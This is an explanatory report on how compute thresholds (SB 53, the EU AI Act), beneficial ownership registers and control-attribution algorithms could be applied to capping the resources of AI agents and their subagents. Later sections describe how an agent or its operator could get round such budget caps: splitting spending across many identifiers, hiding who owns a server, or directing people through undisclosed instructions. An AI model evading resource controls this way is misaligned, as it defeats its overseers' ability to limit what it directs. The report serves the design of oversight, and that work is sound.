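California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of these developers must publish certain information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and tell the state about the risks of using their models internally.

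A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. If a company with $10 billion in revenue puts its AI research into a subsidiary that sells almost nothing, the subsidiary is still a large developer, because the statute counts all of the parent's revenue, whatever the size of its controlling stake.

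The statute doesn't fix a percentage for control. A start-up with $40 million in revenue might have a single investor with 30 percent of the shares, a seat on the board and the right to veto its budget. The investor's billions count only if those rights amount to control. The Federal Reserve answers this kind of question with published presumptions.

SB 53 also adds up computing power, but over time. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training a model in stages.

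The answer is less clear if different companies in a group carry out the stages. Suppose a research company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a sister company fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and it mentions affiliates only in the revenue test. Read literally, the definition covers neither company. A court might find that the sister company was carrying out the research company's plan, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by including "together with its affiliates" in both the computing and revenue tests.

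### Which computation counts in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and takes on duties such as testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The provider can try to show that its model doesn't pose such a risk.

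According to the Act's preamble, a model's total training computation includes computation for work meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Otherwise, a developer could use much of its computation to have one model write training material for another, and report only the second model's training.

Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 explain how to estimate the total. One method starts from the hardware:

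training computation = number of chips × running time × peak speed × average share of peak speed achieved.

A 30-day run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 percent of that peak, uses about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The other method estimates the total from the model's design and the amount of data that passed through it. Either method is acceptable if the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A program could make the hardware calculation from a data centre's logs, once someone has decided which runs contributed to the model.

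The guidelines also count further development as part of the same model, whether the provider or someone acting on its behalf does it. An outsider who changes the model independently normally becomes the provider of a new model if the change used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the outsider can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

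The one-third test is easy to apply, but it covers each change separately. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes it. Three independent firms then improve it in turn, using 1.9 × 10²⁴ each. The final model has taken 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, yet each firm stayed under the limit of 2 × 10²⁴. If the firms were working for the original company, their operations would count toward its total. If they weren't, the one-third test alone makes none of them a provider. The guidelines present the test as indicative and don't bind the courts, so the Commission could still look at the whole chain.

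### When an AI agent rents the chips

All four laws attribute computing power or revenue to companies, and none attributes anything to an AI system. Suppose the purchasing agent from earlier sections rents 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. Under the remote-access rule, the customer is the agent's operator. If the operator is American, with no foreign parent, the rental doesn't count. If it is based in Shanghai, the chips count together with whatever else the company rents there, whether people or software placed the orders, so the operator could not reduce its total by splitting the orders between two agents.

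As with consolidated accounts, a total for the whole company can't serve as a budget for one agent.

The rental falls outside SB 53 and the AI Act for a different reason. They count the computation used to make a model, so the chips an agent uses for its work after release don't add to the total unless it uses them for training. If the agent fine-tunes a copy of an openly published model with more than a third of the computation used to train the original, the EU guidelines would probably make its operator the provider of a new model, even though the operator might not know about the training until the bill arrives.

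A computing budget for an agent could still use parts of these rules. Data centres can count as "linked" because they share work over a network, and a program could apply the same test to whether two agents are using rented machines as one. Aggregate TPP measures different chips in a common unit, unlike the processor-hours on an ordinary cloud bill. The budget would also need a record of which agent ordered the chips. The remote-access rule requires cloud providers to investigate their customers' owners, but gives them no reason to keep that record.

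## How the law finds out who owns what

Every test in the previous sections starts from facts that somebody has to supply, such as who owns the shares, who can sign for the account and who told the nominee what to buy. The people who know these facts often have a reason to hide them. Suppose X secretly owns company A. The law has four main ways of finding out:

- A register: A must tell a government office who owns it.
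- A gatekeeper: a bank must ask who owns A before it opens an account for the company.
- Strict liability: anyone who trades with A owes a penalty if X turns out to be a forbidden customer, whether or not they knew about X, so they have a reason to look.
- A presumption: the law assumes that X controls A unless X shows otherwise.

### The American register

The United States had no national register of company ownership until the Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021. From January 2024, most small companies had to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) puts the number of companies covered in the tens of millions.

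In March 2025, after courts had suspended and restored the deadlines over several months, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) removed the duty for every company formed in the United States. The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies only if it finds that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" to investigators. The Treasury based that finding largely on cost. FinCEN had estimated that the labour for first reports would cost $21.7 billion in the first year and $3.3 billion in each later year. The Treasury added that honest taxpayers own the vast majority of small businesses, but this is weak evidence about usefulness, because investigators need the register for the few owners who are hiding.

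FinCEN announced that a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered in a US state still have to report, and only about owners who are not American. A foreign company whose owners are all American files a report that names none of them. X can therefore stay off the register by forming A in Delaware instead of Cyprus.

FinCEN also plans to delete what American companies and owners have already reported. On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to cancel both rules. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN effectively rewrote the Act and that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules. *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), a press release from the Illinois Attorney General,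 one of the plaintiffs, says the rule exempts 99.9 percent of businesses and that FinCEN will finish the deletion by February 2027. If the states win after that date, FinCEN might have to collect the reports again.

### European registers after the 2022 ruling

The EU has kept its registers of company owners but restricted who can read them. A 2015 directive required every member state to set up a register, and a 2018 directive opened the registers to the public. In November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access because it interfered too much with owners' rights to privacy and data protection.

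Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), a summary by an anti-corruption group, describes what replaced it. Authorities such as police and tax offices have direct access, and banks can use the registers to check customers. Anyone else must show a "legitimate interest" in preventing money laundering or terrorist financing. The law presumes that journalists, academics and campaign groups working on the subject have one. Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer such requests within 12 working days, with one extension of the same length. Approved applicants get a certificate that lasts three years. Owners can ask who has looked them up, but the register must not identify journalists or campaigners.

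From July 2027, the new system requires a company to report a change of owner within 28 days and check its register entry at least once a year. Banks act as a second source of information for the registers. A bank must compare what its customer says with the register and, if it concludes that the entry is wrong, ask the customer to send in a correction within 14 days. A company that can't identify any owner must say so, give its reasons and name its senior managers instead.

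The ruling made it harder for outsiders to check a whole register for errors. Someone who suspects one company can apply for access, but finding patterns across millions of companies requires a copy of the full data. Some member states, such as Latvia, still publish their data, as does the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. Researchers have used the UK data to look for mistakes.

### Loops in the British register

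British companies must report to a register anyone who holds more than 25 percent of their shares or votes, or who can appoint most of the board. In *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021) used the register as it stood on 2 August 2021 to build an ownership graph, a network of people and companies linked by ownership stakes. They built it from about 4.2 million active companies and 4 million holders.

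To find circular ownership, the researchers repeatedly removed every person or company that had no owner and every company that owned nothing, until none were left. After 12 rounds, 517 companies remained. These belonged to loops, and most were in pairs that held shares in each other. This surprised them, because the Companies Act 2006 generally forbids a subsidiary from being a member of its parent.

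That prohibition doesn't make every one of the 517 entries an error or an offence, because two companies can form a loop by each holding 30 percent of the other without either being the other's subsidiary. The loops are rare, at about one company in 8,000. But a program that follows ownership upwards would never reach a person through them, so even a single loop can hide an owner.

Other problems were more common. The researchers deleted 282 entries in which a company appeared as its own owner. The register gives stakes only in bands, such as 25 to 50 percent, so they used the midpoint of each band to add up each company's total. The maximum should then be 150 percent, for a company with four owners who each hold exactly a quarter. They found 25,160 companies above that, one of them at 2,562.5 percent. Some of these entries may be correct, because British law treats each joint holder of a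 share as holding all of it, so a couple who own shares together both report the full stake.

Polovnikov and colleagues also checked the register against SEC filings, in which companies with securities traded in the United States must list their significant subsidiaries. These filings gave 1,362 links between a parent and an active British subsidiary. For 355 of them, about a quarter, the register had no path from the subsidiary to the parent. Some of these failures may come from differences in how the two sources spell a company's name. Where a path existed, the researchers' best method picked the correct parent first 96 percent of the time, so gaps in the data caused far more failures than errors in tracing did.

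For most of the register's history, Companies House, the agency that runs it, had to accept nearly anything a company filed. Since March 2024 it has had the power to question and reject filings, and in November 2025 it began to phase in identity checks for directors and owners. These checks confirm that a named owner is a real person but not that the person owns the company, so a nominee with a valid passport would pass.

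### Banks and company agents as gatekeepers

American banks must still ask companies who owns them, although American companies no longer report their owners to FinCEN. A rule in force since 2018 requires a bank to identify the people who own at least 25 percent of a company and one person who controls it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it may generally accept the company's word that they are the owners.

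Until this year, the bank had to check the company's owners again whenever the company opened another account. FinCEN suspended that duty in February 2026 and proposed on 17 November to end it permanently, with comments due by 19 January 2027. Under the proposal, the bank would check owners when the customer opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures call for a new check. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also stop banks from accepting a taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number and confirm that they may ask about immigration status where other risk factors warrant it.

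WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly. FinCEN estimates that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year (14,554 institutions × 1.5 accounts a day × 250 working days), according to an investor newsletter, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File* (Gayed, 2026). FinCEN does not know how many of these are repeat openings and gave no figure for the savings.

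The main loss would be that banks miss ownership changes that companies would have reported honestly. If A's founder sells the company to X in March and A opens a second account in June, the old rule would have made the bank ask again, and it would probably have learned about X. If A lied about its owner the first time, it would probably have lied again.

The best-known evidence on how well gatekeepers work comes from *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted a company and preferred to keep their ownership confidential, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards say such firms should obtain reliable proof of the client's identity. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper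 identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all.

The researchers varied the emails at random to see what made firms more careful:

- Mentioning the international standards, or the penalties for ignoring them, made firms no more likely to comply.
- Offering to pay extra for confidentiality made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.
- Firms answered fewer emails from clients whose profile suggested corruption or terrorism, but those that did answer often still failed to ask for documents.

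Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

These figures cover only replies to emails. A firm that asked for nothing at first might have asked before it took payment, and one that did not reply could have been cautious or busy. Many American firms also had no legal duty to check, so they ignored an international standard without breaking the law. Still, the results suggest that a gatekeeper whose income depends on the customer needs a stronger reason to ask questions than a reminder of the rules.

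### Penalties for dealing with the wrong party

Strict liability gives companies a reason to find out who owns what. Under most US sanctions programmes, a company that deals with a blocked person can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know it was doing so. Knowledge affects the size of the penalty, which is why OFAC dwelt on what GVA Capital's managers knew about Kerimov.

In 2019 Apple agreed to pay OFAC $466,912 because its App Store kept selling apps for a Slovenian company, SIS d.o.o., and paying it after OFAC put it on its sanctions list. Apple had the information it needed to identify the company, but its screening software missed the match because Apple's records spelled the name "SIS DOO". OFAC had also listed the company's majority owner, but the software missed him because it checked only developers and Apple had recorded him as an account administrator.

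A penalty of this kind works when the supplier can find out the facts. If X owns A through a nominee and neither the register nor the bank has X's name, the supplier can't find it with reasonable effort. It can only accept the risk or refuse customers who look risky, and refusing them shuts out honest companies from the same country or trade. Chip exporters face the same problem because they have a duty to investigate their customers' owners.

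### Making the owner explain

A presumption shifts the burden of proof to the person most likely to have the facts. The Federal Reserve's presumptions of control do this, and a 2017 British law goes further. It lets the High Court issue an "unexplained wealth order" to a foreign politician, or to someone whom investigators reasonably suspect of links to serious crime, if their known lawful income looks too small to have paid for a property. The person must then explain how they bought it. If they don't, and have no reasonable excuse, the court in later proceedings presumes that the property came from crime unless the owner proves otherwise.

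The power has limits. In 2020 the High Court cancelled orders that the National Crime Agency had obtained over three London properties worth about £80 million, held through offshore companies and foundations. The agency suspected that the money came from a dead Kazakh official. The judge ruled that the agency had not fairly weighed evidence that the people behind the structures, the official's former wife and their son, had wealth of their own. She also held that a complicated offshore structure is not by itself a reason to suspect wrongdoing. The agency faced a bill of about £1.5 million for the owners' lawyers, and Parliament later limited the costs it has to pay in such cases.

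The fairness of a presumption therefore depends on the fact that triggers it. Presumptions are hardest on honest people who have lost their records or never kept any.

### What a record for an AI agent would contain

These registers do not list AI agents. To apply the tests in the earlier sections, a checker would need a record of who operates an agent and what the agent can direct. The table lists the record's main entries, who could confirm each one, and what that party would miss.

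| Entry | Who could confirm it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The cloud or model provider that bills for the agent | Who stands behind the company that pays the bill |
| Accounts the agent can spend from | The bank or payment service | Accounts at other institutions |
| Keys to cryptocurrency wallets | Anyone, by asking the agent to sign a test message with the key | Other keys, and other holders of the same key |
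| Companies the agent directs | A company register for the owners, and the company's bank for who approves payments | A private agreement to follow the agent's decisions |
| People the agent pays | The payment service for the amounts, and the person paid for the instructions | Instructions that neither side discloses |
| Subagents | The platform that runs them | Subagents started on other platforms |

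The operator could fill in most of this table from its own logs, but it would be reporting on itself, like a company on the British register. The outside parties make it harder to lie. If the operator leaves out an account, the bank's list will still show the account, provided somebody compares the two.

Each of these parties can confirm that an entry is true but not that the list is complete. An agent can prove that it holds a key by using it, but it cannot prove that it holds no others. An operator can reduce this uncertainty by running the agent on a network that connects only to approved services, or by sending all its payments through one metered gateway.

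### What agent identifiers provide

Several recent proposals would give AI agents something like an identity document. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes attaching an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as one conversation with a chatbot. Anyone dealing with that instance could then look up details such as who deployed it and whether it has caused incidents before.

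*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link an AI agent to the person it acts for. The design extends the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. It uses three digitally signed credentials: one for the user, one for the agent, and one in which the user authorises that agent to do certain things. A shop that receives the third can check who sent the agent and whether it may spend money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases. The user signs a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the mandate goes with the payment.

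These designs would supply the first line of the table and help with part of the second. A payment gate could total everything spent under one user's credentials, and an operator could not reset the total by renaming the agent. But an identifier records only who sent the agent and what it may do, while enforcing a budget also requires a record of what the agent already directs. If the agent pays Ana by ordinary bank transfer and tells her to buy a server, no credential will show the server. If an issuer gives out identifiers freely, one operator could also collect 50 of them and get around a budget by splitting its spending among them. To prevent this, the issuer would have to tie each identifier to a verified operator and then, like a bank, find out who owns that operator.

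### Counting what nobody can explain

Because no record will be complete, a designer has to decide how to treat a holding that is connected with the agent but has no recorded owner. The conservative default is to count it as the agent's until somebody shows otherwise. Suppose an agent has a cap of 100 processors and 60 on record, and its logs then show a working login to a cluster of 80 more with no recorded owner. The default brings the total to 140 and blocks further rentals. If the operator produces a contract showing that a customer lent the login for one job under the customer's control, the total goes back to 60.

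The default removes the reward for keeping poor records. Without it, an agent or operator that hides who owns a server gets more computing power than one that reports the owner. The default also gives the operator, usually the party best placed to keep records, a reason to document everything in advance.

The default rule has to be triggered by a recorded connection, such as a key, a login or a payment with instructions attached. Otherwise it would attribute to the agent every computer in the world whose owner the agent cannot name. The rule therefore doesn't cover connections that nobody has recorded.

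The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a firm has 500 agents, each of which makes 20 new connections a day to outside accounts and machines. If 1 percent of those connections lack a recorded owner, reviewers have to clear 100 cases a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, or about three full-time employees, and the blocked agents wait in the meantime. The reviewers would be tempted to approve everything, and the check would then stop nothing.

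An outsider could also abuse the default. In August 2022, soon after OFAC sanctioned the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, somebody used it to send small sums to celebrities' wallets, so that they had technically received blocked money. A rival could do the same to an AI agent and use up its budget with unexplained deposits. The gate could instead move such deposits to an account that only the operator can use, and count them only if the agent spends them.

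A designer can reduce this burden by matching the amount counted toward the cap to the type of connection. A payment to a supplier with unknown owners would count only for the amount paid, because paying a company gives no power over the rest of its money. A key that can move a wallet's whole balance would count for the whole balance. The designer could also set a small allowance, perhaps 5 percent of the cap, for unexplained holdings. Holdings within it would count toward the cap but wouldn't block anything until a reviewer had looked at them. For an agent that could do serious harm with a few extra processors, the allowance would have to be close to zero.

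## Computing attributed holdings, and budgets passed down among AI agents

Even with a complete record of who owns and directs what, a program must follow the links in the ownership graph, including any that form a circle, to find everything that one holder controls. When an AI agent passes parts of its budget to subagents, the program must also keep those parts from adding up to more than the whole.

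### The company-control rule

Computer scientists have a standard definition of control through shares. In the version that Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs*, apply to Italian companies, x controls z if x and the companies it controls together own more than 50 percent of z. The definition uses the word it defines, so a program works with two rules:

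1. Every person or company controls itself.
2. x controls z if the parties that x controls together own more than 50 percent of z.

The first rule may look pointless, but it brings x's own shares into the sum in the second.

Suppose X owns 80 percent of company A and 30 percent of company C, and A owns 31 percent of C. The program starts with a set that contains only X. In the first round it adds A, because X owns 80 percent of it, but not C, because 30 percent is too little. In the second round, X and A together own 30 + 31 = 61 percent of C, so the program adds C. The third round adds nothing, and the program stops. Multiplying the stakes instead would have given X 30 + 0.8 × 31 = 54.8 percent of C.

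The sanctions rule uses nearly the same calculation. It starts with all blocked persons in the set and adds a company when the set owns at least 50 percent of it, rather than more than 50 percent.

The rule also works for some powers other than shares. Suppose a cryptocurrency wallet has three keys and releases money when any two are used to sign. Each key counts as a third of the wallet. An agent with one key doesn't control the wallet, but if its subagent holds another, the agent controls two thirds, and the program adds the wallet's whole balance to the agent's total. For a wallet that requires two of five keys, the threshold would have to be 40 percent.

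Bellomarini and colleagues propose running such rules before a purchase as well as after it. Italy's government can veto a share purchase that would give a foreign buyer control of a strategic company, and that company may be several steps away from the one whose shares are sold. A payment gate could run the same kind of check on an AI agent's purchases. It would add the proposed purchase to the ownership graph, run the control rule again, and block the payment if the agent's new total exceeded its cap. Even a one-share purchase could exceed the cap, because an agent that owns exactly half of a holding company needs only one more share to control everything below it.

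### Ownership in a circle

Suppose X owns 10 percent of B, C owns the other 90 percent, and B owns all of C. Two answers satisfy the rules. In one, X controls only itself. In the other, X also controls B and C. The second answer is consistent but circular, because X controls B only if C's shares in B are attributed to X, and they are attributed to X only if X controls B, which owns all of C.

Liu and Stoller (2020), in *Recursive Rules with Aggregation*, give an everyday version of this puzzle. Tom will attend a seminar if at least 20 people attend, and 19 others are coming. The rule is consistent with Tom attending, which makes 20 people, and with his staying at home, which leaves 19.

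The round-by-round procedure gives the smaller set because it adds a company only when members already in the set own enough of it. In the circle, X's 10 percent of B is too little, so the procedure stops in the first round.

The procedure always reaches the same answer, whatever order it checks the companies in. Nobody can own a negative number of shares, so adding a company to the set can raise but never lower the set's stake in another company. A company that qualifies in one round therefore still qualifies in every later round. The rounds must end because each one except the last adds at least one company, and the number of companies is finite.

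This set is also the smallest one that satisfies the rules, because any such set must contain X, every company that X owns by a majority, every company those members own by a majority, and so on through each round. Mathematicians call it a least fixed point. *Well-founded and Stable Semantics of Logic Programs with Aggregates* shows that it matches the intended meaning of company control. *The Deductive Database System LDL++* notes that each company enters the set at most once, so the shares it holds count only once even when ownership is circular.

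Programs can apply these rules at a useful scale. Liu and Stoller ran the company-control problem through five implementations on randomly generated networks, and all five gave the same answers, though some were much faster than others. Researchers at the Bank of Italy use a rule engine, described in *The Vadalog System* (2018), on a graph of almost 7 million people and companies. In that graph, the largest group of companies that all own parts of each other has only 13 members.

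The smallest answer can still be wrong in law, because many countries stop a subsidiary from voting shares in its own parent. Suppose B owns all of C, and B's own shares belong to X (30 percent), C (45 percent) and small investors (25 percent). Under the control rule, X controls only itself. But if C can't vote its 45 percent, X has 30 of the remaining 55 percentage points, or about 54.5 percent of the votes. A program can handle this in two passes. It first runs the control rule to find each company's subsidiaries and removes the shares they hold in their parents. It then recalculates the percentages and runs the rule again, which shows that X controls B and, through B, C. This doesn't settle the earlier circle, where B and C each own a majority of the other. Each is the other's subsidiary, so the program would remove both holdings and leave C with no voting shareholder.

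### Exemptions that depend on the answer

Exemptions cause problems when they depend on the group that the program is still working out, but not when they depend on recorded facts. For example, if a rule ignores shares that a bank holds as security for a loan, the program can delete those links before it starts.

Suppose A and B are sister companies that share a warehouse. To avoid counting the warehouse twice, a drafter exempts each company if the other is already counted. Then a group can satisfy the rule by including either A or B but not both, and the program returns whichever version it checks first. If A has $90,000 in the bank and B has $5,000, the total depends on the order in which the companies are listed.

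Another exemption can make a group's membership impossible to determine. Suppose a drafter wants a group to include at most one bank and writes that a bank is excluded if the group contains a bank. If there is only one bank, including it triggers the exemption, which excludes it. The exemption then no longer applies, so the bank is included again.

In both cases, adding a company to the group can disqualify another company or the added company itself, so a company that qualifies in one round may not qualify in the next. The same would happen if a rule subtracted shares that a company had borrowed and sold, because adding that company could lower the group's stake.

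Specialists disagree about what such rules mean. Liu and Stoller discuss a rule that puts something in a set if the set has exactly one member. Under some published theories, both the empty set and the set with that one member are valid answers, while under others only the empty set is. Liu and Stoller also tested a well-known program on a game whose rule refers to positions that are *not* winning. It gave different results when they asked about all positions together and when they asked about each separately, which they traced to a bug.

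A drafter can avoid these problems by basing an exemption on recorded facts or a completed calculation, rather than on the total that the rule is computing. The two-pass treatment of a subsidiary's votes does this.

### Adding up shares of shares

The control rule gives a yes or no for each company. A rule that multiplies stakes gives a percentage, and in a circle the multiplication never ends. Suppose X owns 60 percent of B and C owns the other 40, while B owns 50 percent of C and Y owns the other 50. X's 60 percent of B includes a share in B's half of C, which includes a share in C's 40 percent of B, and so on. Each trip round the circle multiplies the stake by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so X's total share of B is

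60 + 12 + 2.4 + 0.48 + … = 60 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 75 percent.

A matrix does this for every owner and company at once. Let *W* be a table with a row for each owner and a column for each company, where each entry is the owner's direct stake. Multiplying the table by itself gives the stakes through one intermediary, multiplying again gives the stakes through two, and the total is

*W* + *W*² + *W*³ + … = *W*(*I* − *W*)⁻¹,

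where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the two companies, the outsiders' results are:

| Owner | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|
| X | 75% | 37.5% |
| Y | 25% | 62.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

If each company has $100 in the bank, X's share comes to $112.50 and Y's to $87.50, which together make exactly $200.

The formula overstates the holdings of companies inside the circle. In the example, it gives B its own $100, 62.5 percent of C's money, and another 25 percent of B's own money, which comes back through C, for a total of $187.50. C's total is $175, so the two companies seem to have $362.50 between them. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston had to deal with this problem in *The network of global corporate control* (2011), which measured control among 43,060 multinational companies, whose network contains a core of 1,318 firms that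 own parts of one another.

To correct this, Vitali and colleagues delete every link that leads back to the company whose total they are calculating. B then has its own $100 and half of C's $100, for a total of $150. In their example of six companies, each worth 1, the uncorrected formula gives one company a total of 55, and the correction reduces it to 4.7.

A second error affects owners outside the circle. In the earlier example, where X owns 10 percent of B and C owns the rest, X's total is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100 percent. This is correct as a measure of profit, since X is the only outsider and any profit that leaves the circle must go to X. Vitali and colleagues argue that it overstates control, and their method gives X only the 10 percent of B that it owns directly. If each company has $100, B's corrected total is $200 and X's share of it is $20.

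The right figure for a budget depends on voting rights. If C votes its shares in B, X can be outvoted and controls nothing. If C's shares in B carry no votes but B's shares in C do, X controls the whole $200. A program that reads only ownership percentages can't determine which figure is right.

The formula has no answer for a closed circle. If two companies each own all of the other, like the pair of LLCs with no human owner described earlier, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. A program should report such a circle to a reviewer instead of returning a number. Bellomarini and colleagues avoid endless sums in ordinary circles by ignoring any chain whose product falls below a small cut-off.

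### Turning statutes into code

The examples so far use rules simple enough to program from a one-sentence definition. Real attribution rules have exceptions, such as section 318's bar on passing shares through two family steps in a row. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for statutes of this kind.

Section 121 of the US tax code, on the sale of a home, shows why statutes are hard to turn into code. Its opening paragraph exempts the seller's profit if the seller owned and lived in the home for two of the past five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and cancel the exemption if the seller already used the exemption within the past two years. Programmers usually write the special cases first and the general case last, but statutes do the reverse, so a reader who stops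 early can get the wrong answer.

In Catala, the code follows the order of the statute, with each piece next to the paragraph it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two. Exceptions override general rules, and the programmer can state which exception takes priority. The program reports an error if two exceptions apply and neither has priority. The programmer also has to list every fact the law relies on before writing any calculation. For an attribution rule, that means deciding whether "50 percent" refers to votes or value, and on what date it is measured.

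Attribution rules written in Catala would still need the round-by-round procedure. Merigoux and colleagues found no circular references in the statutes they studied, but the ownership data an attribution rule is applied to can still be circular. Catala is also meant for law that leaves little room for judgement, such as taxes and benefits. It could be used to encode the Federal Reserve's percentages, but not to determine whether an investor has a "controlling influence".

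Governments have begun to use code of this kind. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French tax administration has written parts of its tax law in Catala. Since 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to suit digital administration. In 2020, New South Wales translated its community gaming rules into code, and its consumer regulator used that code to build a compliance tool.

Showing that the code matches the law is harder. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews how researchers have checked such programs. Mlang, a re-creation of the French income tax calculation, passed all 476 usable cases in the tax administration's private tests for 2018. The Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another benefits program. These checks mostly compare one program with another,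 so they would miss a mistake that both share. Court decisions would be a better test of an attribution rule.

Language models can now draft code from legal text. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports earlier work in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, translated French tax law into Catala that was syntactically valid 88.8 percent of the time. Valid code can still encode the wrong rule, so the paper proposes using a solver, a program that searches all possible inputs for a counterexample, to check properties that any correct version must have, such as never computing a negative tax.

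A drafter could use the same method to test the rule itself, using a solver to find any case in which a person lowers their total by putting a company between themselves and a holding. Given the sanctions rule, the solver would return a case in which the person owns 49 percent of the intermediate company. A legislature could then decide whether to accept that gap before anyone used it.

### A rule for passing budgets down

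Attribution has to find holdings that others already have. If an agent's operator provides all the money, a program can instead track it from the start. Budget conservation is the property that everything spent by an agent and those it delegates to stays within the original budget. It follows from one condition on every agent:

what the agent spends itself + the allowances it hands out ≤ its own allowance.

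Suppose the purchasing agent has $10,000. It spends $2,000 and gives $5,000 to subagent P and $3,000 to subagent Q. P spends $1,000 and gives $4,000 to another subagent, R. Each agent meets the condition, and together they can spend at most $2,000 + $1,000 + $4,000 + $3,000 = $10,000.

A proof by induction shows that an agent and the agents below it together never spend more than that agent's allowance, however many agents there are.

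- **Agents at the bottom.** An agent that hands out nothing can spend only its own allowance, because the payment gate blocks anything more. The claim holds for it.
- **Agents higher up.** Take an agent whose direct subagents all satisfy the claim. Each subagent's branch spends at most that subagent's allowance. The agent's whole branch therefore spends at most its own spending plus the allowances it handed out, which the condition keeps within its own allowance.

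The argument starts at the bottom and moves up one level at a time, and it reaches the agent that received the original budget because every chain of delegation is finite.

The condition must include the agent's own spending. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* that their proof fails without it. If the rule limited only the allowances an agent hands out, an agent with $10,000 could hand out $10,000 and also spend $10,000. Five agents in a chain could each do this and spend $50,000 in total.

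The condition also has to hold for each resource separately. An agent that is within its limit on money may still exceed its limit on computing time, and having money left over doesn't make up for the excess.

### Costs that appear only afterwards

*Agent Contracts*, published in January 2026, opens with a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The system had no budget and no rule for stopping.

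The paper tests conservation on a team of three agents, one to research a topic, one to analyse the results and one to write a report. In 50 trials, each on a different topic, the allowances never added up to more than the team's total. This is a weak test because the software blocks any allocation above the total, so a breach would have meant a programming error.

In one of the trials, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it, an overrun of 40 percent. The monitor works between calls to the language model, and the final count of tokens arrives only when a call ends. It can prevent the next call but can't stop one that is already running, however many tokens that call uses.

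The system holds 10 to 15 percent of the total in reserve, which helps with small overruns. A stricter gate would set a maximum length for each call, deduct that maximum before the call starts, and return the unused tokens afterwards. An agent with 5,000 tokens left could not start a call that might use 6,000. Ordinary purchases are easier to limit because the price is known before the gate approves the payment.

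Budgets may also reduce what agents achieve. In another experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without. They used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem with the contract and 34,606 without it. They solved 52.9 percent of the problems with the contract and 60 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The contract also allowed only three attempts instead of six, so the drop in token use didn't come from the token budget alone.

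### Checking the plan before anyone starts

Talluri and colleagues' system, presented in May 2026, checks the condition before calling any language model. It first plans which agents will work on a coding task and what allowance each will get. A program then visits every agent and every link between them once, adds up the allowances, and rejects the plan if any agent would hand out too much. Retries draw on the same allowance as the first attempt, so a failing agent can't get more by retrying.

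The plan covers six quantities: rounds of work, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handovers. In the paper's example, the coordinating agent may use 100 tool calls and 500,000 tokens, and its three subagents receive a total of 100 tool calls and 160,000 tokens. The check accepts this plan, but under the full condition the coordinator can't make any tool calls itself, because it has allocated all 100 to the subagents.

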